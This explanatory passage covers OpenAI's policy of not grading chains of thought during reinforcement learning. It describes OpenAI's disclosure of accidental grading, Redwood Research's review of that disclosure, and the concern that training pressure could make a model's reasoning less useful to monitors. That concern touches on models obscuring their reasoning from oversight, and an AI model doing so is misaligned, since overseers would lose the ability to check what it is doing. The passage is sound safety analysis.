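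OpenAI's policy is therefore to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it disclosed that it had graded some by mistake. In some training runs, AI graders had read transcripts that included the reasoning, and their scores had influenced the reward, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's evidence left it less worried about these particular incidents, and Redwood mostly agreed. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful to monitors. It has kept the policy and is working on better safeguards against accidental grading.

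The policy keeps the chain of thought out of the score, but training can still alter it, because the reasoning affects the answers and training rewards the answers. The chain of thought is similar in this way to the hours that a university doesn't count when it promotes researchers. OpenAI therefore needs to keep checking how informative the reasoning is, and it describes doing so during training and before release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.
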